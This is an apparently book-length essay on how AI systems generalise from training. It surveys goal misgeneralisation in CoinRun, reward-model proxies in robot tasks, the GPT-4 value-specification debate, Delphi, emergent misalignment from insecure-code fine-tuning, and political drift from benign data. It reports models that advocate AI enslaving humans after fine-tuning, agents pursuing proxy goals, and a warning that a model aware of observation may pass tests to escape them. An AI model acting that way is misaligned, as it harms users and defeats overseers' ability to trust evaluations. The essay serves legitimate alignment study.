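Children seem to acquire moral distinctions that nobody explains to them, which makes them a natural test of how far induction can go. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), the legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail argues that experience could not have taught them these distinctions, so the mind must supply some of the principles itself. He adapts an argument the linguist Noam Chomsky made about grammar. Children of three or four already use a person's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result. Adults make finer distinctions. Most accept diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but reject throwing a man in front of it to save the five. They usually can't state the principle behind these judgements, so they can hardly have taught it to their children, and a child sees few examples that would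 reveal it.

The weak point is the step from "nobody teaches it" to "nobody could learn it". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues use the size principle to challenge this step. They consider the difference between doing and allowing. A child learning a rule from examples of violations could take it narrowly, as forbidding people to bring about an outcome, or widely, as also forbidding them to let it happen. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the wide one, so no example of a violation can rule out the wide rule. The narrow rule's violations sit inside the wide rule's in the same way that S × M sits inside S.

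Children constantly let things happen. If a rule covered allowing an outcome as well as causing it, adults would often have reason to scold a child for leaving someone else's mess on the floor, so the absence of such scoldings would be evidence for a narrower rule. Nichols and colleagues read transcripts of parents talking to young children and found that the parents almost always corrected something the child had done. In their experiments, adults learned unfamiliar rules from sample violations. When the samples showed only people who produced an outcome, participants tended to infer that the rule didn't apply to someone who merely left it in place. When the samples included people who had left it in place, participants applied the rule to such people too.

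But the size principle can't explain why participants reached the narrow reading after a single violation. With one example, the factor is 1/(1 − f), so even if half of all possible violations of the wide rule were cases of allowing, the odds would only double. The participants must have started with a bias towards narrow rules, and a defender of Mikhail could say that this bias is innate.

Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols (2017) tested another explanation in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*. Most rules that people meet forbid actions, so people may have learned to expect this of new rules. Goodman called such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. In one study, participants learned either three rules that forbade producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it, and then met a new rule. Those who had learned the wider rules were more likely to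 think that the new rule forbade both. In another study, three wide rules had a greater effect than one. In a last study, participants who had seen laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These experiments make it hard to argue that the distinction can't be learned from ordinary experience. They don't settle how children learn it, because the participants were adults who already understood the difference between doing and allowing and had a lifetime of experience with rules. The size principle doesn't help a learner that can't represent this difference, because the narrow rule isn't among the rules it considers.

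For the mimicking figures, overhypotheses look more promising than the size principle. A learner might notice that people prefer real medicine to a convincing fake and real friends to flatterers, and expect them to prefer real happiness to an imitation too. The learner would need wide experience of what people care about, which a language model may get from its earlier training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

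A neural network doesn't come with a list of candidate rules and their prior probabilities, so researchers have to test it on separating cases to find out which rule it has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that play simple video games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward.

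In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though training rewarded the intended one. The reward was correct in every level, so mislabelling didn't cause the failure.

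The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than at seeking the coin. A developer who tests a system on separating cases needs such a baseline, because the unintended rule will often produce the right result by chance.

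The 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin, and that variety didn't help. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and more reliably still when the share was higher. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

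The 2% figure is not a safe minimum. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, which they gradually enlarged. The agents improved, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training permits the wrong goal whenever levels that separate it from the right one are rare enough. They also prove that training is more robust when an adversary picks levels to expose the agent's failures. Their theorem doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, and this varied between the two games even though the gaps were similar.

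In CoinRun, two parts of the same agent learned different things from the same levels and reward, which shows how much depends on the learner. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. They shared most of their visual processing. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The actor ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its scores. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

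Two further experiments tested other kinds of gap. In one, an agent was rewarded during training for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, and nothing in the training data made that choice wrong. In the other, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents pursued keys as if they were valuable in themselves, and not just a means to the reward. They went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless, and some even tried to reach the keys shown in their inventory display.

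A proxy is a measure that goes along with the intended value in the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to settle on a proxy when it is simpler to detect than the intended goal or comes up more often. An agent can move right without recognising coins, and it finds keys before it can open chests. These explanations are plausible, and the failures recurred when the researchers repeated training from different random starting points. But the explanations came after the results, and the paper left the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work.

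### Accurate reward models that mislead

The agents in CoinRun received the correct reward throughout training. A system that learns its reward from labelled examples can go wrong earlier, when the reward model learns a proxy. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

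For each task, they used a known true reward to rank 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a reward model on the rankings, checked it on new pairs, and then trained a robot to maximise the model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
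| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one, by about 45 to 3 in the reaching task, so the poor results weren't due to a failure to maximise the learned reward. As with the held-back tank photographs, the new pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and they lacked the kinds of movement that the robots later learned.

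The feeding task shows how a proxy can arise from the right feature. In nearly all the recorded movements, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and the signed difference in position fell together. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed difference, so it rated a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the head and beyond.

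In the reaching task, the proxy was a feature irrelevant to the goal. Fast joint movements happened to be weakly correlated with high scores in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from the reward model's input. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and had to stay in the input.

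Sometimes the reward model lacked a concept. Scratching requires the robot to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance and not press too hard. The model had all the measurements it needed to work this out, but it failed to do so even with more data, a larger network and perfect rankings. When the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place, performance improved dramatically. The model could in principle represent the intended rule, but it more easily found simpler patterns that fit the rankings. A system that could work out from many details whether something has a mind may likewise learn a simpler pattern instead.

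A reward model also needs information about what the rankings depend on. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when its reward model had all the relevant information, but only 4.0% of the time when the reward model had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the 4.0% rate reflects the reward model's failure to learn what good feeding was.

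High test accuracy was a poor predictor of these problems. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The experiments used small networks and simulated tasks, and the rankings came from a formula instead of people.

### Reward models that have seen mostly successes

Much larger models have a related problem. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three recent reward models that use a video of a robot and the instructions it was given to score how well it is doing. Public robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, because most robots learn by imitation and developers filter out the failures.

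In a video of a success, elapsed time, visible progress and the quality of the work rise together. One of the models, ReWind, is trained to predict what fraction of a successful video has elapsed at each moment. A rule that scores only apparent progress fits such data perfectly, and so does a rule that also takes off points for damage. ReWind also trains on some negative examples, but its developers make them by altering successful videos, and the results don't look much like real accidents. The Dopamine model learns from automatically generated progress labels. GVL has no special training for the task and uses GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, to assess the frames.

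Tian and colleagues compared the models with people who had watched real robots and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. They measured how often a model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Turning objects and pouring | low to mid 0.6 range |
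| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

Individual videos show where the models go wrong. In one, a robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocks the lid into the bowl, but all three models still give the attempt high scores. In another, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and spills some of them, but the scores from GVL and ReWind keep rising.

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking things up. Agreement on the hardest tasks improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt, showing when the score should drop.

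This supports Tian and colleagues' case for collecting more failures, though not conclusively. They tested the remedy only on GVL, which had not been trained on robot successes, so the experiment doesn't show that a shortage of failures caused the other two models' errors. The examples also came from the same tasks that GVL scored, and may not help with unfamiliar ones. Tian and colleagues point out that people judge the same attempts accurately without feeling them, in reply to the objection that the models lack information about force and touch. So the lack of that information probably doesn't explain why a model's score rises when nuts visibly fall off a plate.

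## What a language model adds from its earlier training

The CoinRun agents and the small reward models that misled the simulated robots learned only from their training cases. A language model, by contrast, is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Only afterwards does a developer fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The pretraining text is full of dolls, actors, robots, flatterers and people who hide their feelings, so the model's training included many examples of the difference between a happy mind and the signs of one before it reached the first labelled example.

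Rule M is therefore among the language model's candidates from the start, but experiments show that fine-tuning can favor some candidates over others in ways that developers neither intended nor expected.

### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023, people argued publicly about how much this earlier knowledge is worth. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) wrote that researchers at MIRI should now expect aligning AI with human values to be easier than they used to think. His evidence was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally wrote.

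Barnett was concerned with a task that lies between understanding human values and caring about them, which is to produce a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. He expected that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 itself cared about maximising that function. He also did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to be ignorant of human values, and he asked readers not to interpret his post that way.

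Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well include bearings if anyone could build one, but improving them is no reason to become hopeful about building it.

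Soares objected to Barnett's standard. He thought that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does not identify anything a powerful optimiser could safely maximise, and that ordinary people can't directly identify such a thing either. He accepted that careful people could do it indirectly, by describing a process for working out what they want. But he thought a superintelligence directed to follow a language model's picture of human judgement would probably do much worse than one directed to follow careful humans, because small flaws in the model's picture of how humans reflect would grow into large differences in the outcome.

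Barnett asked for a concrete prediction of something people can do that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent the indirect approaches that researchers have since proposed for specifying a superintelligence's goals. He acknowledged that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. The discussion may have made little progress because no observation of a current model seems likely to change either man's mind.

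### What the 2015 paper expected

The paper in which Soares introduced the mimicking figures supports part of each account. He clearly separates knowing what people intend from acting on it. He also comes close to describing a language model when he suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to work out that they care more about whether happy-looking things have brains than about nearby breezes. The difficulty would be designing the system to "use this information in exactly the right way". This passage is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI's worry was that a system wouldn't know what people intend, and it agrees with what Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2023.

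However, the same paper describes a hypothetical learner that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest. It also says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task". If someone asks a present-day language model what could be wrong with a world full of smiling figures, the answer will probably mention minds in the first few lines and leave out wind patterns. Barnett is right that finding the right questions, which the 2015 paper listed as an open problem, has become much easier, at least for distinctions that people have written about.

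His evidence about behaviour is harder to assess. Soares warned in 2015 that a system which knows it is under observation may pass every test, because passing is its only way out of the test environment. This warning limits what anyone can conclude from GPT-4's good conduct in conversation. But it applies equally to a system with excellent values, so it gives no reason to think GPT-4 pursues something else.

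A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point without the argument about MIRI. He wrote that around 2015, many people who thought about AI safety expected a general AI to receive a fixed goal with a subtle flaw and pursue it to a literal extreme, whereas language models usually don't treat instructions that way. This is a fair description, but it leaves open what happens when developers use labels to change the model itself.

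### Why a familiar concept may still lose

One participant in the discussion said that language models seem to make human values very short to specify, since a program can now query a model about what is good in a single line of code. Another replied that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system is evaluating. Even so, querying the model helps only if the system acts on the answer.

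Another reply is that the rule a learner selects depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with the unintended ones, given everything the model already represents. Suppose again that each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability. If a learner without pretraining needs 200 bits for rule S and 210 for rule M, rule S starts out about 1,000 times as probable. Pretraining might supply concepts that reduce the figures to 20 and 30 bits. Both rules are then far easier to express, but the ratio between them is still about 1,000. If the figures fall to 20 and 22 bits instead, the ratio drops to 4, and a little evidence would be enough to reverse it. So pretraining helps to the extent that it narrows the gap between the rules, and we can't infer that it has narrowed the gap just because the model understands both concepts.

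Rob Bensinger, another researcher at MIRI, argued that the gap would tend to persist because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A system that is wrong about chemistry will make failed predictions, but caring about the wrong thing need not make its predictions any worse. A critic replied that training can penalise wrong preferences just as it penalises wrong beliefs, if enough of the examples concern preferences.

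The critic is right about labelled cases, but the difference Bensinger described reappears in unlabelled ones. If a model wrongly believes that wax figures feel pain, thousands of ordinary sentences about wax figures will count against the belief during pretraining. But if it rates a wax figure too highly, nothing corrects the rating until someone labels a wax figure or something the model treats as similar. The important question is then which cases the model treats as similar, and experiments can answer it.

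### Delphi and 1.7 million moral judgements

In an early experiment, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, compiled from several existing datasets. Their system, Delphi, reads a short description and returns a short verdict, such as "it's wrong". It learned that a few added words can change the verdict, so that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

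Human evaluators agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that had not been fine-tuned on moral judgements, reached 52.3% when asked without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not give a language model human values. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures only GPT-3's answers, and a model may represent a moral distinction that does not show when it is asked a question without examples. Two years later, GPT-4 could answer such questions without a dataset of moral judgements on Delphi's scale, though its developers had trained it extensively to be helpful and harmless.

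Delphi's own figure calls for the same caution as the result on the held-back tank photographs, because its test situations came from the same sources as its training data. After the researchers put Delphi on a website, visitors tried other kinds of situations and found that adding a cheerful qualification could reverse a verdict. At one point Delphi approved of committing genocide if it made everybody happy. It had probably learned to treat phrases about making people happy as a sign that an act was acceptable, because in its training data they nearly always accompanied acceptable acts and no labelled example paired one with an act as wrong as genocide.

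*Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment*, the team's later assessment from 2025, presents Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalised better than language models without the extra training, but had limited cultural awareness and was susceptible to pervasive biases. The researchers had come to favour hybrid systems, which combine judgements learned from examples with explicit moral principles. Their experience suggests that pretraining and a very large number of labels can together work well on ordinary cases but still leave large errors on unusual ones.

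### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Delphi's labels were about morality, but fine-tuning on data with no obvious moral content can also change how a model treats people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming.

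On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as writing that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. In later experiments with the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the selected questions was about 50%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in a broad range of situations.

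The examples fit at least two rules. A model could learn to write insecure code or to be an assistant that harms its users. The data doesn't separate these rules, because every example is a request for code. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had users ask for it openly, for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, which shows that the requests affected which rule the models learned.

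The code was the same in both experiments, but supplying it meant deceiving the user in one and helping the user in the other. A learner without pretraining could not know that these are different kinds of act, so the result is good evidence that knowledge from pretraining affects how a model fills gaps in its fine-tuning data. A value learner needs this sort of sensitivity to subtle distinctions. Here it led the model to generalize from bad code to bad conduct of other kinds, although the developers had not labelled any example as an instruction to do that.

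### Why training prefers the broad rule

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated this preference in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They used datasets, such as bad medical advice, that make models trained on them give harmful answers in many other areas too. They first had to find out whether a narrow solution exists, meaning a change that makes the model give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour.

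A model can be trained to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave much as before, but ordinary fine-tuning does not produce this result. Soligo and colleagues obtained it by adding a penalty to the training. On prompts from outside medicine, the penalty grew as the fine-tuned model's word probabilities moved away from those of the original. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They could then compare the resulting model with one produced by ordinary fine-tuning.

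They measured efficiency by how well each solution fits the medical data for a given amount of change to the model. The changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's internal numbers can be scaled up or down together without altering their direction. At comparable overall sizes of change, the general solution had a lower loss, meaning that it predicted the bad medical answers better. Training moves step by step from the original model in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so it tends to reach an efficient solution first.

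The narrow solution was less stable than the general one. Adding noise to the learned changes increased its loss faster. When training continued on the same medical data without the penalty, the model also drifted from the narrow solution towards general misalignment. A developer who reached the narrow solution could therefore lose it in the next round of fine-tuning.

Soligo and colleagues found that pushing a model's internal activity in the general direction changed its predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than pushing it in the narrow direction did, which hints at where the preference comes from. Pretraining has apparently given the model a prominent representation of something like a harmful character, which it can use in many kinds of text, but no equally prominent representation of a person who is harmful only about medicine. A small change to a widely used feature fits the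 medical data better than an exception built from scratch. This is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple relative to the concepts the model learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to get around the bias by changing the training process. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size to move the model away from the solution it had reached. They looked for two runs where one learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved clearly better elsewhere. The differences they found were small, and shrank further as they added evaluation questions. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the model fit its training data better. The search covered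 only one dataset and one model, so a better schedule may exist, but it does not seem easy to find.

Another of their results is harder to explain by a harmful character. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from a public archive of chemistry questions, one with the answers readers had voted up most and one with those they had voted down most. Both caused some broad misalignment, although the unpopular answers caused more. Good answers to chemistry questions give little reason to suspect a malicious author. Some of the damage may come from forgetting, in which further training on almost anything weakens a model's earlier safety training. The educational-code control shows that forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since that dataset was as narrow as the harmful one. A broad change after fine-tuning could therefore come from a harmful character or from forgetting.

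### Two hundred answers about economics

Insecure code and bad medical advice are recognisably harmful, so a careful developer might hope to avoid the problem by checking the data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested data that would pass such a check. They wrote 200 questions about economics and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers are written in dry academic prose, stick to economics and are factually defensible. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each of the three sets of answers.

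To measure how far the effect spread, they asked the models about subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans. Another language model judged the political lean of each answer. For a prompt p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = average score after fine-tuning − average score before,

where a positive number means a move to the left. The researchers called the number of unrelated categories with a significant shift the breadth of the generalisation. They also built datasets that resemble what a business might really use, including 50 answers to questions about human resources and 62 about business and finance.

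| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Human-resources guidance | 50 | +0.15 |

Training on fifty of the human-resources answers, which explain individual complaints in terms of systems and structures, moved the model almost as far to the political left as training on 200 left-leaning answers about economics. Models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise. Their choices between east and west did not change, which suggests that this effect comes from the word "right" more than from any political idea.

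Several checks support the main finding. The models' answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Graham and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced the judge with multiple-choice questions that a program could score. The models' accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of its earlier level, so the economics data had not simply damaged them. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model from Google, shifted in the same directions but by less (−0.04 and +0.09).

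Training on the balanced answers, which served as a control, moved the model to the right politically. The researchers infer that economics written as balanced has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. Language models typically lean left before such training, so a dataset that its writers consider neutral can still shift a model's politics.

Eight of the test questions asked the model for its opinion of a particular group of people. After training on right-leaning economics, 28% of the answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. The paper's explanation is that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers questions on every subject as that person would.

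That explanation doesn't fit all the results. The researchers also used two sets of 85 prompts, one probing for far-right views and one for far-left views, many of which push the model towards extremes. Training on right-leaning economics raised the extremity of answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.09 to 0.28 on the far-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the far-left ones. A model that had taken on a right-wing identity should not have become just as receptive to far-left prompts. It seems more likely that the model became less reluctant to go along with the user in general, on top of a real political shift.

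An experiment on food safety comes closer to the difference between S and M because it separates an answer's content from its tone. Graham and colleagues took 100 scientifically accurate answers and rewrote them in the voice of a glossy wellness magazine, keeping the content. A model trained on the rewritten answers became less willing to challenge dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The model learned from the tone of accurate answers to be sympathetic where correction was needed. The broader scores are less reliable, since even the scores on control questions shifted by 0.27, perhaps because the judge was responding to tone.

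### Examples in the prompt as a preview

Instead of training a model on examples, a developer can put a few of them in the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Graham and colleagues used it to measure how much of the shift comes from associations the original model already has. They put five randomly chosen training examples in the instructions to GPT-4.1, asked the same test questions, and repeated this with five different selections.

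On new economics questions, the prompted model shifted nearly as far as the fine-tuned one. On other subjects, it usually moved in the same direction but much less. The researchers call this difference amplification. The difference is partly due to an unequal comparison, because fine-tuning made four passes through 200 examples, while each prompt contained only five. Still, prompting takes little compute, and the results suggest that it can show the direction of a side effect before any fine-tuning.

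Previewing the effect of fine-tuning by prompting with the data is much less informative when the preview shows no shift. Fine-tuning sometimes caused a substantial shift on subjects where prompting had caused none. The researchers also prompted the model with the insecure code of Betley and colleagues, and it did not become broadly misaligned. They regard this as evidence that prompts can't override safety training. But fine-tuning on the same data does produce the misalignment, so a developer who relied on the preview would miss a serious problem.

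Adding ordinary examples of helpful answers to the training data is a common remedy for such shifts, but it worked unevenly here. When the data contained equal amounts of both, the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of ten political categories, while the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and remained significantly different in all ten. The ordinary examples don't contradict the political rule, so there is no reason to expect them to eliminate it. They give the model more cases in which its original behaviour fits the labels, and how far that carries over to politics again depends on the learner.

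### Predicting the side effects of training on a value

If fine-tuning on one value regularly changes others, developers would like to know which ones before they start. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned a model's answers to a question would be after fine-tuning, using its internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026).

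Researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic published to describe how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open language models, from the Olmo and Qwen families, on one value at a time. In one method, the models learned from 4,000 ranked pairs of answers in which one answer clearly served the value better. In the other, they learned to imitate synthetic answers that expressed the value.

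To see what each model had learned, the researchers used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model has to choose. A language model scored how far the choices favoured a given value. Let a be the average score for value v₂ before training on value v₁, and let a′ be the score afterwards. The transfer score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a.

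A positive G is the share of the possible improvement that took place, and a negative G is the share of the existing support that was lost. Suppose a model favours honesty in 60% of relevant scenarios. If training it on kindness raises the figure to 80%, it has closed half the remaining gap, so G = 0.5. If the figure falls to 30%, it has lost half its support, so G = −0.5. The score can exaggerate small changes near the top of the scale. A rise from 95% to 97% gives G = 0.4, although only one choice in fifty has changed.

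Liu and colleagues had models trained by both methods for 49 of the 66 values, and they measured each model's effect on all 66. They then tried to predict these scores from how similar the trained value was to the measured one. The obvious way to measure similarity is to use a standard program to compare the meanings of the values' written descriptions. The alternatives start with examples in which the model answers a prompt once in support of a value and once against it.

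In one of these alternatives, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged the activations over the supporting answers and over the opposing answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a persona vector, a direction inside the model that corresponds to acting on the value. Two values count as similar if their directions point the same way. A developer can make this comparison before training begins, because it doesn't require the training data or the test scenarios.

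The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put all pairs of values in the right order and 0 when the predicted order is unrelated to the right one. Predictions based on the descriptions scored 0.05, and the best methods based on activations scored 0.45. The highest possible score was about 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training may not be. For example, training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse.

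A correlation of 0.05 means that the wording of two values barely predicts whether training on one will affect the other, so reading a list of values is a very poor way for developers to check that its items fit together. Comparing only the text of example behaviours gave better predictions, even with the same program that had failed on the descriptions. So part of the improvement comes from looking at what a value recommends in practice, and part from looking inside the model.

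A correlation of 0.45 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks (0.45² ≈ 0.2). A developer could use them to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

Liu and colleagues also used the predictions to measure how similar the values in a set were. They trained one of the Qwen models on 64 sets of six values, inserted a message that went against the set into each model's conversation, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on more similar values were more likely to return, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured similarity from the descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. A set may still need dissimilar values to cover what people care about, so this result isn't a reason to choose only similar ones.

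The four models arranged the values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their similarity tables, despite differences in family, size and training method. If pretraining on similar text produces this shared arrangement, a side effect found in one model is worth looking for in others. Comparing several models would also be a weak check on how models will fill a gap in the examples, since they may all fill it in the same wrong way.

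For subtle distinctions, the study's design matters as much as its results. The researchers drew 66 values from a real developer's document but dropped 17 of them, about a quarter, from the training on ranked pairs because six public preference datasets contained too few suitable examples. They also left pairs of values with very similar descriptions out of the test scenarios, since it is difficult to write a situation in which such values conflict.

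Those are the situations where a small difference between two values would show. "Make people happy" and "make people look happy" are worded similarly and lead to the same action in nearly every situation, and a filter of this kind could well remove the scenario with the mimicking figures. A model might have a high average score across many scenarios about happiness while following rule S in all of them. A developer can use the transfer score to see that training for warmth is likely to affect honesty, but not to find out which of two nearly identical values the model has learned, unless someone writes a scenario that separates them.

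## Estimating how much a small gap can cost

Suppose a value learner rates mimicking figures slightly too highly. The damage depends at least as much on what the system can build and how widely it searches as on the size of the error. The same error can destroy all the value in one setting and less than 5% of it in another.

### Why optimisation pushes ignored variables to extremes

In a 2014 remark that Soares quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the result may be highly undesirable.

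Suppose a company programs a delivery van to arrive as early as possible and doesn't mention fuel. The van will drive at top speed, because burning more fuel saves time. The company doesn't mention the van's colour either, but the colour stays the same, because repainting the van saves no time. An ignored variable goes to an extreme only if changing it helps the objective, often because the variable and the objective compete for the same resources.

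Soares applies this to Hibbard's plan to reward a machine for signs of human happiness. He imagines a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that show what looks like positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in a small region of this space, where the objects are about two metres tall and have moral worth. Maximizing only their number leads out of that region, because the largest numbers require small sizes, and the smallest things that can mimic an emotion have little moral worth. Shrinking the objects from two metres to two millimetres allows a billion times as many to be made from the same amount of material.

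Soares compares this to linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum within linear limits. A best solution to such a problem always lies at a corner of the permitted region. He thinks that, for intuitively similar reasons, other objectives also tend to have their best solutions at the edges of what is possible. But a curved objective can have its best point well away from any corner, so this is not a general rule.

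Designers might respond by forbidding figures, and then by forbidding drugs that make people look happy. Soares objects that the system would still be maximising the number, so it would turn to the next available method, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. Designers also can't expect to think of every method in advance. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), an evolutionary algorithm had to develop an oscillating circuit. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation that included only the features the engineers considered relevant would not have revealed this solution.

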